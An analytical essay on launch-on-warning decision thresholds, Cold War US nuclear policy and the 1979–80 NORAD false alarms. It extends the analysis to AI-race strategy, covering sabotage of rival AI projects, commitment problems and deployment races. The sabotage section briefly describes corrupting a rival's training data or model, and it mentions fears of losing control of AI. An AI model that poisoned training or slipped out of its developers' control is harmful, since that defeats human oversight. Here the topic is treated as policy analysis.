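Both sides do best if both wait. Suppose, though, that there is a known chance P that the other side will attack even when it should not, because its leaders are irrational, someone makes a mistake, or they secretly prefer war. A side that never attacks by mistake itself can then compare its two choices:

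value of waiting = (1 − P) × 1 − P × 0.5

value of attacking = (1 − P) × 0.5

If P is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4, so the side should wait. If P is 0.6, waiting is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2. The two choices are equally good when P is 0.5.

In this version of the game, the players' expectations of each other either add nothing to the original danger or make war certain. If P is below one half for both sides, neither has a reason to attack and each knows this about the other, so further rounds of suspicion change nothing. If P is above one half for one side, the other will attack in self-defence, the first side can foresee this, and both attack.

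Schelling did get a gradual spiral once he gave the two sides imperfect warning systems. Such a system can miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for an attacking plane. With the same equipment, a government can make one of these errors rarer only by accepting more of the other. A government that becomes more afraid of a surprise attack will usually demand less evidence before it retaliates, which makes it more likely to launch by mistake. Its enemy is then in more danger and has a reason to demand less evidence too. Each government's adjustment is sensible on its own, but together they leave both worse off. Depending on the numbers in the model, the process either levels off or keeps escalating.

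Exposed missiles worsen the spiral because they make it more damaging to miss a real attack. They also make it useful to reassure the enemy. Schelling compared the two sides to business partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. Similarly, a government might gain by paying for its enemy's warning system or by visibly reducing its own ability to attack by surprise.

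### How sure a president would have to be

In a footnote, Schelling gives a test that also works for a president who has just received a warning. Let *p* be the probability that the warning is true, V the harm that launching would avoid if it is true, and C the harm that launching would cause if it is false. Launching pays only if the expected harm avoided is greater than the expected harm caused:

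p × V > (1 − p) × C

Rearranged, this becomes

p > C / (C + V)

Schelling states the rule in terms of odds, comparing the loss from attacking wrongly with the loss from wrongly failing to attack. In the game above, both losses are 0.5, so the threshold is again one half.

C is enormous because launching on a false warning starts a nuclear war. The numbers here are illustrative, and only their relative size matters. C is 100. In the first case, the silos hold the country's only means of retaliation, so losing them would be a disaster in itself, and V is 25. The threshold is then 100 / 125, or 0.80, so the president should launch only if the warning is more than 80 percent likely to be true.

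Now suppose the country also has missile submarines at sea, which would survive the attack and could retaliate later. Launching the silo missiles early saves much less, so V might be 1. The threshold rises to 100 / 101, or about 0.99. A president who was 90 percent sure of the warning should launch in the first case and wait in the second. *Air Force Magazine* introduced its printing of Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* with a call for forces that need not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory", a description that fits submarines better than silos.

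V is easy to set too high. Launching does not stop the warheads already on their way, so the people they will kill do not count towards V. Launching only lets the president use the missiles before they are destroyed, which might help the president destroy weapons the enemy has not yet fired or resist the enemy's demands afterwards.

Deterrence does not count towards V either. A reputation for launching on warning may discourage an attack, but once an attack has begun, the reputation has failed to prevent it. A government could therefore reasonably want its enemy to believe that it would launch on warning while hoping that its own president would wait. American officials who disagreed about launch on warning were often addressing different questions, either what the enemy should believe or what the president should do.

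### The dispute in Washington

The supporters talked mainly about deterrence. Harold Brown made this case as early as 1970, as a member of the American delegation to the arms limitation talks with the Soviet Union. According to the National Security Archive, he thought the ability to launch on "unambiguous" warning would make an attack on the Minuteman missiles "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. He admitted it was not a "sure tactic" and did not necessarily want to make it a doctrine. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the government, also thought launch under attack could strengthen deterrence. Frank Perez, an intelligence official at the State Department, reasoned that the Soviets could see for themselves that the United States could launch the missiles in time.

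The RAND analysts who studied the question in 1975 wanted the United States to develop the ability to launch under attack as a deterrent, but they advised against announcing the policy. They also thought that saving the ICBMs was not important enough to justify committing the country to such a launch.

At a National Security Council meeting that year, Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, said that Minutemen launched on warning could by themselves cause 80 million Soviet casualties. He and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep Moscow guessing about whether the United States would launch on warning. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, added that it was "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational". Fred Iklé, who ran the government's arms control agency, objected that the posture was dangerous and "accident prone". He made his case publicly in a 1980 *Washington Post*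 article, "The Growing Risk of War by Accident".

The most common objection to launch on warning was the risk of false alarms. In 1969 some senators who opposed missile defences suggested launch on warning as another way to protect the silos. An analyst on the National Security Council staff drafted a rebuttal, noting that half the initial reports from one type of warning radar were false. Nitze took the threat to the silos very seriously, but he thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. He listed two alternatives for the United States, which were to acquire a first-strike capability of its own or to move its missiles to sea. If it did neither, he feared that it might "be forced" into launching on warning anyway.

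McNamara wanted to rely on numbers for protection instead. His furious remark about building 10,000 Minutemen implied that with enough missiles, some would survive any attack and nobody would need to hurry to launch. He was proposing to reduce V in the formula by buying more missiles. The National Security Archive reports that he still objected to launch on warning long after he left the Pentagon.

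William Odom, an army officer on Carter's National Security Council staff, made the most detailed criticism of the launch-under-attack option after it had entered the war plan in 1979. He thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that the ICBMs were under attack, although a few weeks later some of those systems helped to expose a false alarm. He also objected to the targets, and that objection applies even if the warning is reliable. The option aimed the Minutemen at Soviet silos that would already be empty and at some conventional military targets. Launching them would have done little to limit the damage to the United States, and Odom feared that it would provoke a major Soviet response.

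It could also have weakened the rest of the retaliation. If the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, explosions from the first American warheads would destroy many of those arriving behind them, an effect that planners call fratricide. Odom wanted Brown to withdraw the option, but Odom's boss probably never passed his memo on.

Other officials, analysts at the Pentagon, worried in 1978 about who would control the decision if an attack cut communications with the president. The government would need a way to transfer authority within minutes to somebody who was alive and briefed. The president and every possible successor would have to understand the warning systems thoroughly beforehand. The analysts agreed with Brown that the option might improve deterrence, but thought it was no way to keep an effective ICBM force if deterrence failed.

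Brown could be right about deterrence and Odom about the launch itself. But a credible threat requires real preparation. To persuade the Soviets that it might launch its missiles before they were destroyed, the United States needed fast crews and a working plan. In a crisis, the president would then have a launch option ready to use, and advisers might recommend it.

### Reagan's compromise

Carter's 1980 directive had made launch-on-warning options available without making them policy. Reagan's *National Security Decision Directive Number 13*, dated 19 October 1981 in the Reagan Library's file list for *NSDD-13* (2011), told planners not to rely on launch on warning but to keep Moscow uncertain about whether the United States would do it. The restriction covered only launches that could not be undone, and Reagan still wanted bombers to be ready to take off on warning.

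A country can keep the option to launch on warning without relying on it. Reagan wanted nuclear forces and command systems that could survive an attack, including a reserve that the United States could hold back for a long time, so that retaliation would not require a decision within minutes. But the launch-under-attack option stayed in the war plan.

Uncertainty about whether the United States would launch on warning was meant to deter Soviet planners. Nitze estimated that they would need 2,000 warheads to attack 1,000 silos, and they would have to plan to use them without knowing whether the missiles would still be there. If they thought there was even a one-in-three chance that the silos would be empty, the attack would be a very poor gamble. The United States could deter an attack this way without promising to launch, provided that the Soviets took the possibility seriously.

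Bombers are an exception because sending them up by mistake does much less harm. If C is 1 instead of 100 and V is still 25, the threshold falls from 0.80 to about 0.04, so it makes sense to send them up on quite weak evidence. That figure is too low if the sight of American bombers taking off would frighten the Soviets into acting.

The weakness of the compromise is that uncertainty may make an enemy more dangerous. In 1970 Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation to the arms talks, granted that Soviet uncertainty about launch on warning might have "some deterrent value", but he thought a mistaken Soviet view of American policy would bring more "risk and danger". If Soviet leaders believed the United States would fire on warning, they would have to fear American false alarms as well as American attacks. By Schelling's reasoning, they might then demand less evidence before launching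 their own missiles.

Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet specialist on the United States, told an American official around 1970 that neither side would wait if it received warning of an attack, and that each would empty its silos. During Carter's presidency, American intelligence reported that as much as 70 percent of the Soviet ICBM force could be ready to launch in about three minutes, though the Soviets may not have had this ability until the early 1980s. Both sides' readiness to launch quickly gave each a reason to worry about the other's mistakes, though it does not prove that each was reacting to the other.

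Reagan's directive was still in force after the Soviet Union collapsed. Later administrations revised it several times, but Clinton was the first president since Reagan to rewrite it fully, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Clinton Orders Revised Nuclear Weapon Policy* (1997).

### Why submarines did not end the pressure

A launch from the silos could wait if the missiles on submarines would survive an attack and the president could use them. The interviewee in the WGBH archive complained that the charts showing the Minutemen's vulnerability ignored some 600 of these submarine missiles. The pressure to launch remained partly because officials doubted that the president could use them.

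Wohlstetter had seen this difficulty in 1958. He expected Polaris submarines to survive an attack well but have trouble receiving orders afterward, because an enemy could jam long-distance radio and destroy the communication centres. A president who doubted the radio links would have a reason to launch on weaker evidence even if every submarine was safe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that V is 1 if orders can reach the submarines and 25 if they cannot. With a 10 percent chance of losing contact, the average V is 3.4 and the threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.97. With a 50 percent chance, the average V is 13 and the threshold is about 0.88.

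In mid-1981 Pentagon analysts found that the command system was very fragile. They considered an attack in which Soviet submarines fired at the command system first. Even with American forces on full alert, the attacks on command and communications would come only three and a half minutes after the first missile left the water. No combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order in that time.

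This finding increases the pressure to launch early, but also shows that an early launch would probably fail. The analysts thought it extremely unlikely that the command system could reliably carry out a launch under attack. Communications that could survive an attack would help more than a quicker launch, because the president could wait and still reach the submarines. The Reagan administration therefore pushed to improve the command system.

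The war plans were another reason for haste. Since the early Cold War, American planners had prioritized "time-urgent" targets such as Soviet missile sites, bomber bases and command centres, which they wanted to destroy as soon as possible. The National Security Archive counts about 600 of these among the Minutemen's main targets in the early 1960s. Planners assigned an average of 1.67 missiles to each because some would fail on the way. That comes to about 1,000 missiles, the size of the force McNamara approved.

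Submarine missiles seemed poorly suited to this job. An article in *The New York Review of Books* describes the strategists' belief that only land-based missiles were accurate enough to hit a silo, and that submarine missiles could hit nothing smaller than a city. The Pentagon worried that a surprise attack would destroy the Minutemen and leave the president with no response except to attack Soviet cities, after which the Soviets could destroy American cities in return. If the strategists were right, V was well above 1, because only the missiles in silos could be used against weapons instead of people.

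In a 1987 interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Garwin explained why the United States could not destroy the missiles the Soviets had left after a first strike. The Soviets would certainly have prepared those missiles to launch under attack, and would fire them as soon as they saw American missiles coming. No American missile, whether from a silo or a submarine, could arrive quickly enough to catch them on the ground.

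The whole category of time-urgent targets has a serious problem, because striking quickly helps against few of them. An ICBM that can launch in three minutes will be gone before an American warhead arrives, and a buried command post will still be there the next day. The targets in between include bombers that need an hour to get away and missiles that a careless enemy has left unready. They might justify some haste, but they are weak grounds for giving a president seven minutes to decide.

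Fear that the missiles were vulnerable could make a crisis more dangerous even if the silos were safer than people thought. The National Security Council committee that discussed the Minutemen in 1971 asked how American leaders would behave in a crisis if they believed much of their force was exposed. The leaders might put the missiles on higher alert to be ready to launch on warning, and the Soviets might take this as preparation for an attack. *Launch under Attack* (Steinbruner, 1984) regarded the pressure to adopt the strategy as a symptom of growing instability in the nuclear balance.

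## What a state would lose by waiting while a rival's AI takes off

A president who rides out a missile attack may lose a thousand missiles in half an hour. A government that waits while a rival's AI takes off would keep all its weapons at first, but it would lose the chance to stop the rival's project. Later it might lose its nuclear deterrent as well.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals by non-nuclear means, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's infrastructure, but the rivals' nuclear weapons would still deter it from going too far. A state with a strategic monopoly could neutralise even those weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that the rival might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone. A government might therefore want to stop a project even if it trusted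 the people running it.

### Why a promise would not be enough

The rival could promise not to abuse its future power, but would have little reason to keep that promise once it had the power. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon described it in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), a paper on why states fight when a bargain would spare both the losses of war. Robert Powell developed the idea in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006), where he emphasised large and rapid shifts in power.

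An invented example shows how the problem can lead to war. Two states, A and B, are competing over something worth 100, of which 10 comes in the next year and 90 later. If they fight now, A has a 60 percent chance of winning everything. B's AI is about to take off, so in a year A's chance will be only 10 percent. Each side loses 15 by going to war, whether or not it wins.

value of war now to A = 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45

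value of war now to B = 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25

An even split would give each state 50, so both would prefer it to war. B could give A its half by handing over all of the first year's 10 and promising 40 of the remaining 90. But in a year B could expect 0.9 × 90 − 15 = 66 from a war, so it would demand at least that much and leave A no more than 24. A foresees this, so it can count on at most 10 + 24 = 34 from peace. War now is worth 45 to A, so it attacks.

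If A's chance of winning fell only to 40 percent, B could expect just 39 from a later war. B would do better by keeping its promise, so A could safely accept the deal. A slower takeoff would also help, because the two states could renegotiate after each small shift in power.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions that AGI might help countries make binding commitments. But A would need those commitments before B's takeoff, when the technology might not yet exist.

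### The threat of sabotage

Under MAIM, A would warn B that it will sabotage any bid for dominance, hoping that B never makes one. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI superpowers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage and hard to protect.

"Superintelligence Strategy" arranges the possible attacks as an escalation ladder. Spies first break into the developers' phones and workplace messages to learn how the project works. Hackers or insiders can then corrupt the training data or the model itself, so that the finished AI performs poorly. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so the developers might blame a bug. If covert sabotage fails, the attacker can openly hack the cooling systems or nearby power plants, then bomb the data centres, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

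A government could try to protect its data centres by burying them. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

Critics doubt that the threat would work. Rendall and colleagues question whether either superpower would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's 2025 essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Rendall and colleagues also think it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a project. They list a 2025 RAND commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI Advantage*, among the differing views on that point. Even a successful attack might only delay the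 project, because developers can restore a corrupted model from a backup and start again.

Timing is a further weakness. Waiting a day to retaliate doesn't weaken a missile submarine's threat, but a saboteur has to strike after the project looks dangerous enough to justify an attack and before it is too late. Secrecy is also a problem, because B must know about the threat to be deterred by it, but covert sabotage works best when B doesn't know where to look.

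*Superintelligence Strategy* answers some of these objections. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments could disable AI projects mostly with cyberattacks and would probably never need to bomb anything. A developer would also have to worry about every capable rival, since any one of them might decide to disable the project. If no rival could reach the data centres, one could still threaten something else that the developer's government valued. But that threat would be less believable, because the rival would be risking war with a nuclear power over a computing project.

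Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that the alternatives are worse. They think a voluntary pause would collapse because neither side could verify it, and that China would not sit idle during an American project to build superintelligence first. Their argument gives good reason to expect frightened governments to try sabotage, whether or not anyone recommends it, but weaker reason to expect the fear of sabotage to stop a project, especially if the developers think they can finish before anyone acts.

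### Starting a conflict

Unlike a president who launches on warning, a government that sabotages a rival's AI project would be starting the conflict, even if it was right about the danger. The rival may have broken no law and attacked nobody, and its allies would see the saboteur as the aggressor.

Sabotage does have the advantage that a government can adjust it. Hackers can call off an operation, and the rival can repair a corrupted model, whereas nobody can recall a missile. Sabotage can also range from a few extra chip failures to the destruction of a whole site. A president can choose a small nuclear option, but the enemy would have only minutes to work out that it was small. If its first cyberattack fails, a government can try again, although the defenders will learn from every attack they discover. Launch on warning allows no second attempt, because within half an hour the silos will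 be either empty or destroyed.

Bombing a data centre is closer to launching a missile, because the attacker cannot undo the damage or bring back the dead, and everyone will know it happened.

Because a government can start with a small attack, evidence too weak to persuade it to bomb a rival's data center might be enough for it to corrupt a training run there. Covert attacks can still make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win.

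### When it pays to act

Sabotage requires a different rule from the threshold for launching on warning, because it may fail and because the attacker pays for it even if the warning is true. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is about to become dominant, *s* the chance that sabotage would prevent this, L the loss if the rival dominates, and K the cost of acting, including any retaliation. Acting is worthwhile only if

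p × s × L > K

This compares acting now with never acting, but a government could also wait for better evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.5 and L is 100. Suppose also that sabotage has a 40 percent chance of working now and a 30 percent chance in a month, when the government will know whether the warning was true.

value of acting now = 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 − K = 20 − K

value of waiting = 0.5 × (0.3 × 100 − K) = 15 − 0.5K

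K is halved in the second line because the government will act only if the warning proves true, which has a probability of one half. Waiting reduces the benefit of sabotage from 20 to 15 but also reduces K by half on average, so waiting is better when K is more than 10.

| Cost of acting (K) | Value of acting now | Value of waiting a month | Best choice | Best choice if sabotage could not work in a month |
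|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 12.5 | Act now | Act now |
| 15 | 5 | 7.5 | Wait | Act now |
| 25 | −5 | 2.5 | Wait | Do nothing |

The last column resembles a missile attack. If the chance of success fell to zero, as it does for a missile in its silo when a warhead lands, waiting would be worth nothing and the government would have to decide on the evidence it had. In the AI case, the chance might fall more slowly, and a government that could still act next month with somewhat worse odds would have much less reason to hurry.

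Weaker evidence makes waiting more attractive. If *p* is 0.2, waiting is better whenever K is more than 2.5. If *p* is 0.9, the government has little left to learn and should act at once if it acts at all. The example also makes the optimistic assumption that intelligence agencies will settle the question within the month. If they learned nothing, the government would have given up a quarter of its chance of success for no benefit.

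K depends heavily on the risk of escalation. Suppose a nuclear war would mean a loss of 200, twice the loss from domination by the rival. A 10 percent chance that sabotage leads to nuclear war then adds 20 to K, which cancels the whole benefit of acting now. A covert attack with a 1 percent chance of leading to nuclear war adds only 2.

### Which states would attack

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined when AI might tempt a state into a preventive attack. RAND later published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025) quotes the study's four main variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, and they correspond roughly to the terms in the formula.

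- **The expected shift in the balance of power.** Its size determines L, and its speed affects how quickly *s* falls.
- **The effectiveness of a preventive attack.** This is *s*.
- **The cost of a preventive attack.** This is K.
- **How inevitable conflict with the rival seems.** The study counts coercive demands as conflict, as well as war. A government that expects either will put *p* higher.

Burdette and Demelash considered three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's, whereas MAIM is mainly about a state that is behind attacking the leader. Their view makes sense if AGI gives the leader better weapons and better protection against retaliation, because K would then be lower for the leader than for the state that is behind.

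Hendrycks and colleagues mention two nuclear cases that also involve a state that was ahead. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States attacked neither country, which fits the study's view that preventive war is unlikely even when a government has a motive for it.

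Preventive war becomes more likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and more likely still if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark sees a dilemma, because advisers who convince a president that AI will transform the world may also make the president more willing to attack. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely but might also lead governments to neglect the danger of losing control of AI.

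Uncertainty about AGI might also strengthen the pressure to attack, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they cannot measure, according to an abstract reposted as RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race towards artificial general intelligence"). A vague fear of an enormous L strengthens the pressure to attack, while doubt about *p* discourages leaders from taking the risk.

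RAND has built a game called Breakwater to study when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, and how beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks that players take. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) presents the results of early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. Games like this can reveal options and misunderstandings that a formula leaves out, but players who bomb an imaginary data centre face no real retaliation, so how often they attack is a poor guide to the probability of war.

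Rendall and colleagues agree there are reasons to doubt that either superpower would attack, but say a government might still risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban Missile Crisis. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

### The suicide region

A state that fears falling behind could also race harder. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two states deciding when to deploy AGI. Waiting longer lets a state do more safety research, but the other may deploy first. The model does not include sabotage.

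AGI is worth V and costs I to deploy. It works safely with probability π, and otherwise it causes a catastrophe that does D in damage to each state. S is the share of V that goes to the state that comes second.

value of deploying first = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

value of coming second = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The catastrophe harms both states whichever of them causes it, so it appears in both lines and cancels out when a state compares them.

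Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is 60, D is 100, I is 10, π is 0.5 and the loser gets nothing. Deploying first is worth 30 − 50 − 10 = −30, and coming second is worth −50. Each state expects to lose by deploying, but to lose more if the other deploys first, so it deploys first.

With the other numbers unchanged, deploying first is better than coming second whenever V is above 20, but it has a positive value only when V is above 120. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". If D rises from 100 to 1,000, the lower threshold stays at 20 and the upper one rises to 1,020. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which the states race at an expected loss, without discouraging either from going first.

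The race intensifies if each state thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose a state gives its own system a 50 percent chance of working safely and its rival's only 40 percent. With D at 100, the lower threshold falls from 20 to zero. The state would deploy an AGI worth nothing to it to keep the rival from deploying a more dangerous one.

These results assume that the rival will deploy if the state waits. If both waited, neither would suffer the catastrophe or lose anything by deploying. In the first example both would get zero, which is better than −30. Tan contrasts the model with RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first. Their game takes place before the race begins, whereas Tan's states are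 already racing. When Philip Root adds the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation to his model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies*, he also finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. A large shared danger can therefore encourage restraint, but only if each state believes that the other would also hold back.

Tan also assumes that the loser of an AI race has no second strike. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives as long as its retaliatory forces deter an attack, and a first strike is less attractive the more destructive a war would be. In Tan's AI race, the winner dominates the loser in every field, including military power, so the loser cannot retaliate or resist. This is why S is close to zero in the model.

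A loser that still had a working nuclear deterrent could refuse many of the winner's demands. The model has no term for nuclear weapons, but a larger S can roughly represent their effect. If S is 0.4, the thresholds in the first example become 100 and 200, so neither state would deploy at a V of 60. The suicide region disappears when S reaches about 0.45. Whether the region exists therefore depends on how much the loser could keep, and so partly on whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent.

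### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues list several ways AI might weaken a rival's nuclear deterrent. It could make the ocean "transparent" by revealing where submarines are, or locate land-based mobile missile launchers. It could confuse an enemy with elaborate deceptions. It might also design a missile defence good enough to stop the missiles that survived a first strike.

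Fearon doubts that these methods would succeed. According to Rendall and colleagues, his chapter "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that states could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani have also argued that nuclear deterrents would probably survive.

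The very high standard an attacker would have to meet supports the sceptics. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all ten only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). Even at 99 percent each, there is nearly a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine can destroy many cities. The attacker would also have to deal with bombers and mobile missiles, and could not test the whole plan beforehand.

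But the chances might not be independent. A new sensor that could find one submarine might find all of them, and a cyberattack on the command system could disable the whole fleet without sinking any of it. The defender's countermeasures would also have to keep up with a quickly improving AI. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that people trying to predict whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

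Fearon's side has the better case for the first months or years after a takeoff, when the leader would still have to build and deploy its new weapons. Nobody can say much about a superintelligence that had decades to work on the problem. But a government facing a takeoff has to decide about the earlier period, when it would probably still have its deterrent.

A surviving deterrent reduces the loss from waiting. Suppose the government's submarines would still protect it from conquest, so that L in the act-or-wait example is 40 instead of 100. The benefit of acting now falls from 20 to 8, so sabotage with a cost of 10 is no longer worthwhile. The benefit of waiting a month also falls, from 15 to 6, and at the same cost of 10, waiting is only slightly better than doing nothing.

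### From AI fears to faster launches

An AI takeoff could make a missile emergency worse. A government that expected a rival's AI to find its submarines would worry about all its nuclear forces as American officials once worried about the Minuteman missiles. In the earlier illustration, the launch threshold would fall from about 99 percent to 80 percent if the submarines were no longer safe.

Rendall and colleagues warn that fears of a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger" in a crisis even if the fears were unjustified. So the danger would exist even if the rival's AI could not find the government's submarines. A rival that understood this would have reason to reassure the government that its submarines were safe, but that reassurance would face the same commitment problem as the rival's other promises.

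Governments might also hand more of the launch decision to machines. Rendall and colleagues note that several countries have given assurances against this, but they doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit. They expect automation to appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. As a precedent, they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system, which was designed to order retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders.

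AI could shorten the time for a nuclear decision well before anyone has a superintelligence. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that US and Chinese experts want their governments to prepare in case an AI system disrupts the command of nuclear forces or carries out a military cyberattack. The experts think Washington or Beijing could have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. The radar that can confirm incoming missiles would not help a president determine who ordered a cyberattack, or whether anyone did.

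## False missile warnings and how they were caught

The case for waiting rests largely on the risk that a warning is false, and American officers have handled many false warnings. After a run of alarms in 1979 and 1980, Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated for the Armed Services Committee. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports that between January 1979 and June 1980, officers conferred 147 times, or about once every four days, about a detection that might have threatened North America. They also held 3,703 routine conferences about harmless detections and changes to the sensors.

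The data came together at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Three other command posts also received warnings: the Strategic Air Command's headquarters, the Pentagon's war room and a backup war room in Maryland. If something looked wrong, duty officers at the four posts held a Missile Display Conference to compare what they saw. If the NORAD commander thought a threat was possible, a Threat Assessment Conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started precautions to protect the forces. Only a Missile Attack Conference would include the president, and by October 1980 nobody had called one.

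### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979 the screens in Cheyenne Mountain showed a mass Soviet missile attack, with more than 200 submarine missiles already in flight. NORAD's computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The warning came from a test scenario that had got into the live system. The fullest official account is a memo from Harold Brown to President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*.

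NORAD's operators could not tell at once that the display was false, so they began the procedures for a mass attack. But the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the sensors, and within sixty seconds officers there noticed that it did not match the display. The warning satellites and radars were working, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had detected no submarine missiles. The war room called a Threat Assessment Conference, which judged the alarm false less than six minutes after it began. The officers saw no need for a Missile Attack Conference, and nobody told Carter or Brown during the alarm.

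The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data went out for three minutes and gives a longer time, eight minutes, for NORAD to declare itself confident that there was no attack. Both accounts could be right if the officers on the call dismissed the alarm before NORAD gave its formal assessment. Eight minutes is longer than the president's entire decision window on Blair's timetable.

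Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off during the alarm, though the president was not aboard. The IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) states that American bomber and missile forces also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Brown had reasons to play the incident down, but it would have been foolish to misstate the alert level in a top-secret memo to the president.

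The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation moved into the live display in a way that nobody could explain. Engineers could not reproduce the failure, and four months later NORAD's commander still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. This casts doubt on the popular story, told for example in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. Forbidding people to load training tapes would not protect against a fault that nobody has found.

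The story of the telephone calls is also doubtful. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, heard it from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. As Gates heard it, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. One minute before he meant to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

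The National Security Archive dated these calls to 9 November, and UPI (2019) also put that day's alarm at 3 a.m. The details fit 3 June 1980 better. The alarm that night began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, the count on one screen went from 200 missiles to 2,020, and Odom listened to the conference call, which he described as "eerie" in a memo that the National Security Archive later published. Brzezinski may have combined two incidents. If so, the popular version gives the wrong date for the calls, but a false alarm would still have come within a minute of reaching the president.

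### The faulty chip of June 1980

A faulty circuit in NORAD's message equipment caused the alarm of 3 June. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. Each message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. The circuit, which was in the equipment that prepared these messages, began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

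Brown's memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), is detailed enough to reconstruct the alert minute by minute. The Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and within seconds the number jumped to 200. In less than two minutes, the Command had ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Six minutes after the first false display, the screen showed 2,020 ICBMs. The war room's screen was blank until the twelfth minute, when it showed 200 missiles. Shortly afterwards it showed 220 ICBMs, all supposedly already landed.

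NORAD's screens showed no attack, because NORAD received its data by another route. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers at all the posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern and the screens at different posts showed different attacks. It still took 32 minutes to end the Threat Assessment Conference and another minute to stand the bombers down. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because its crew was following the procedure for a Threat Assessment Conference. The plane stayed up for several hours.

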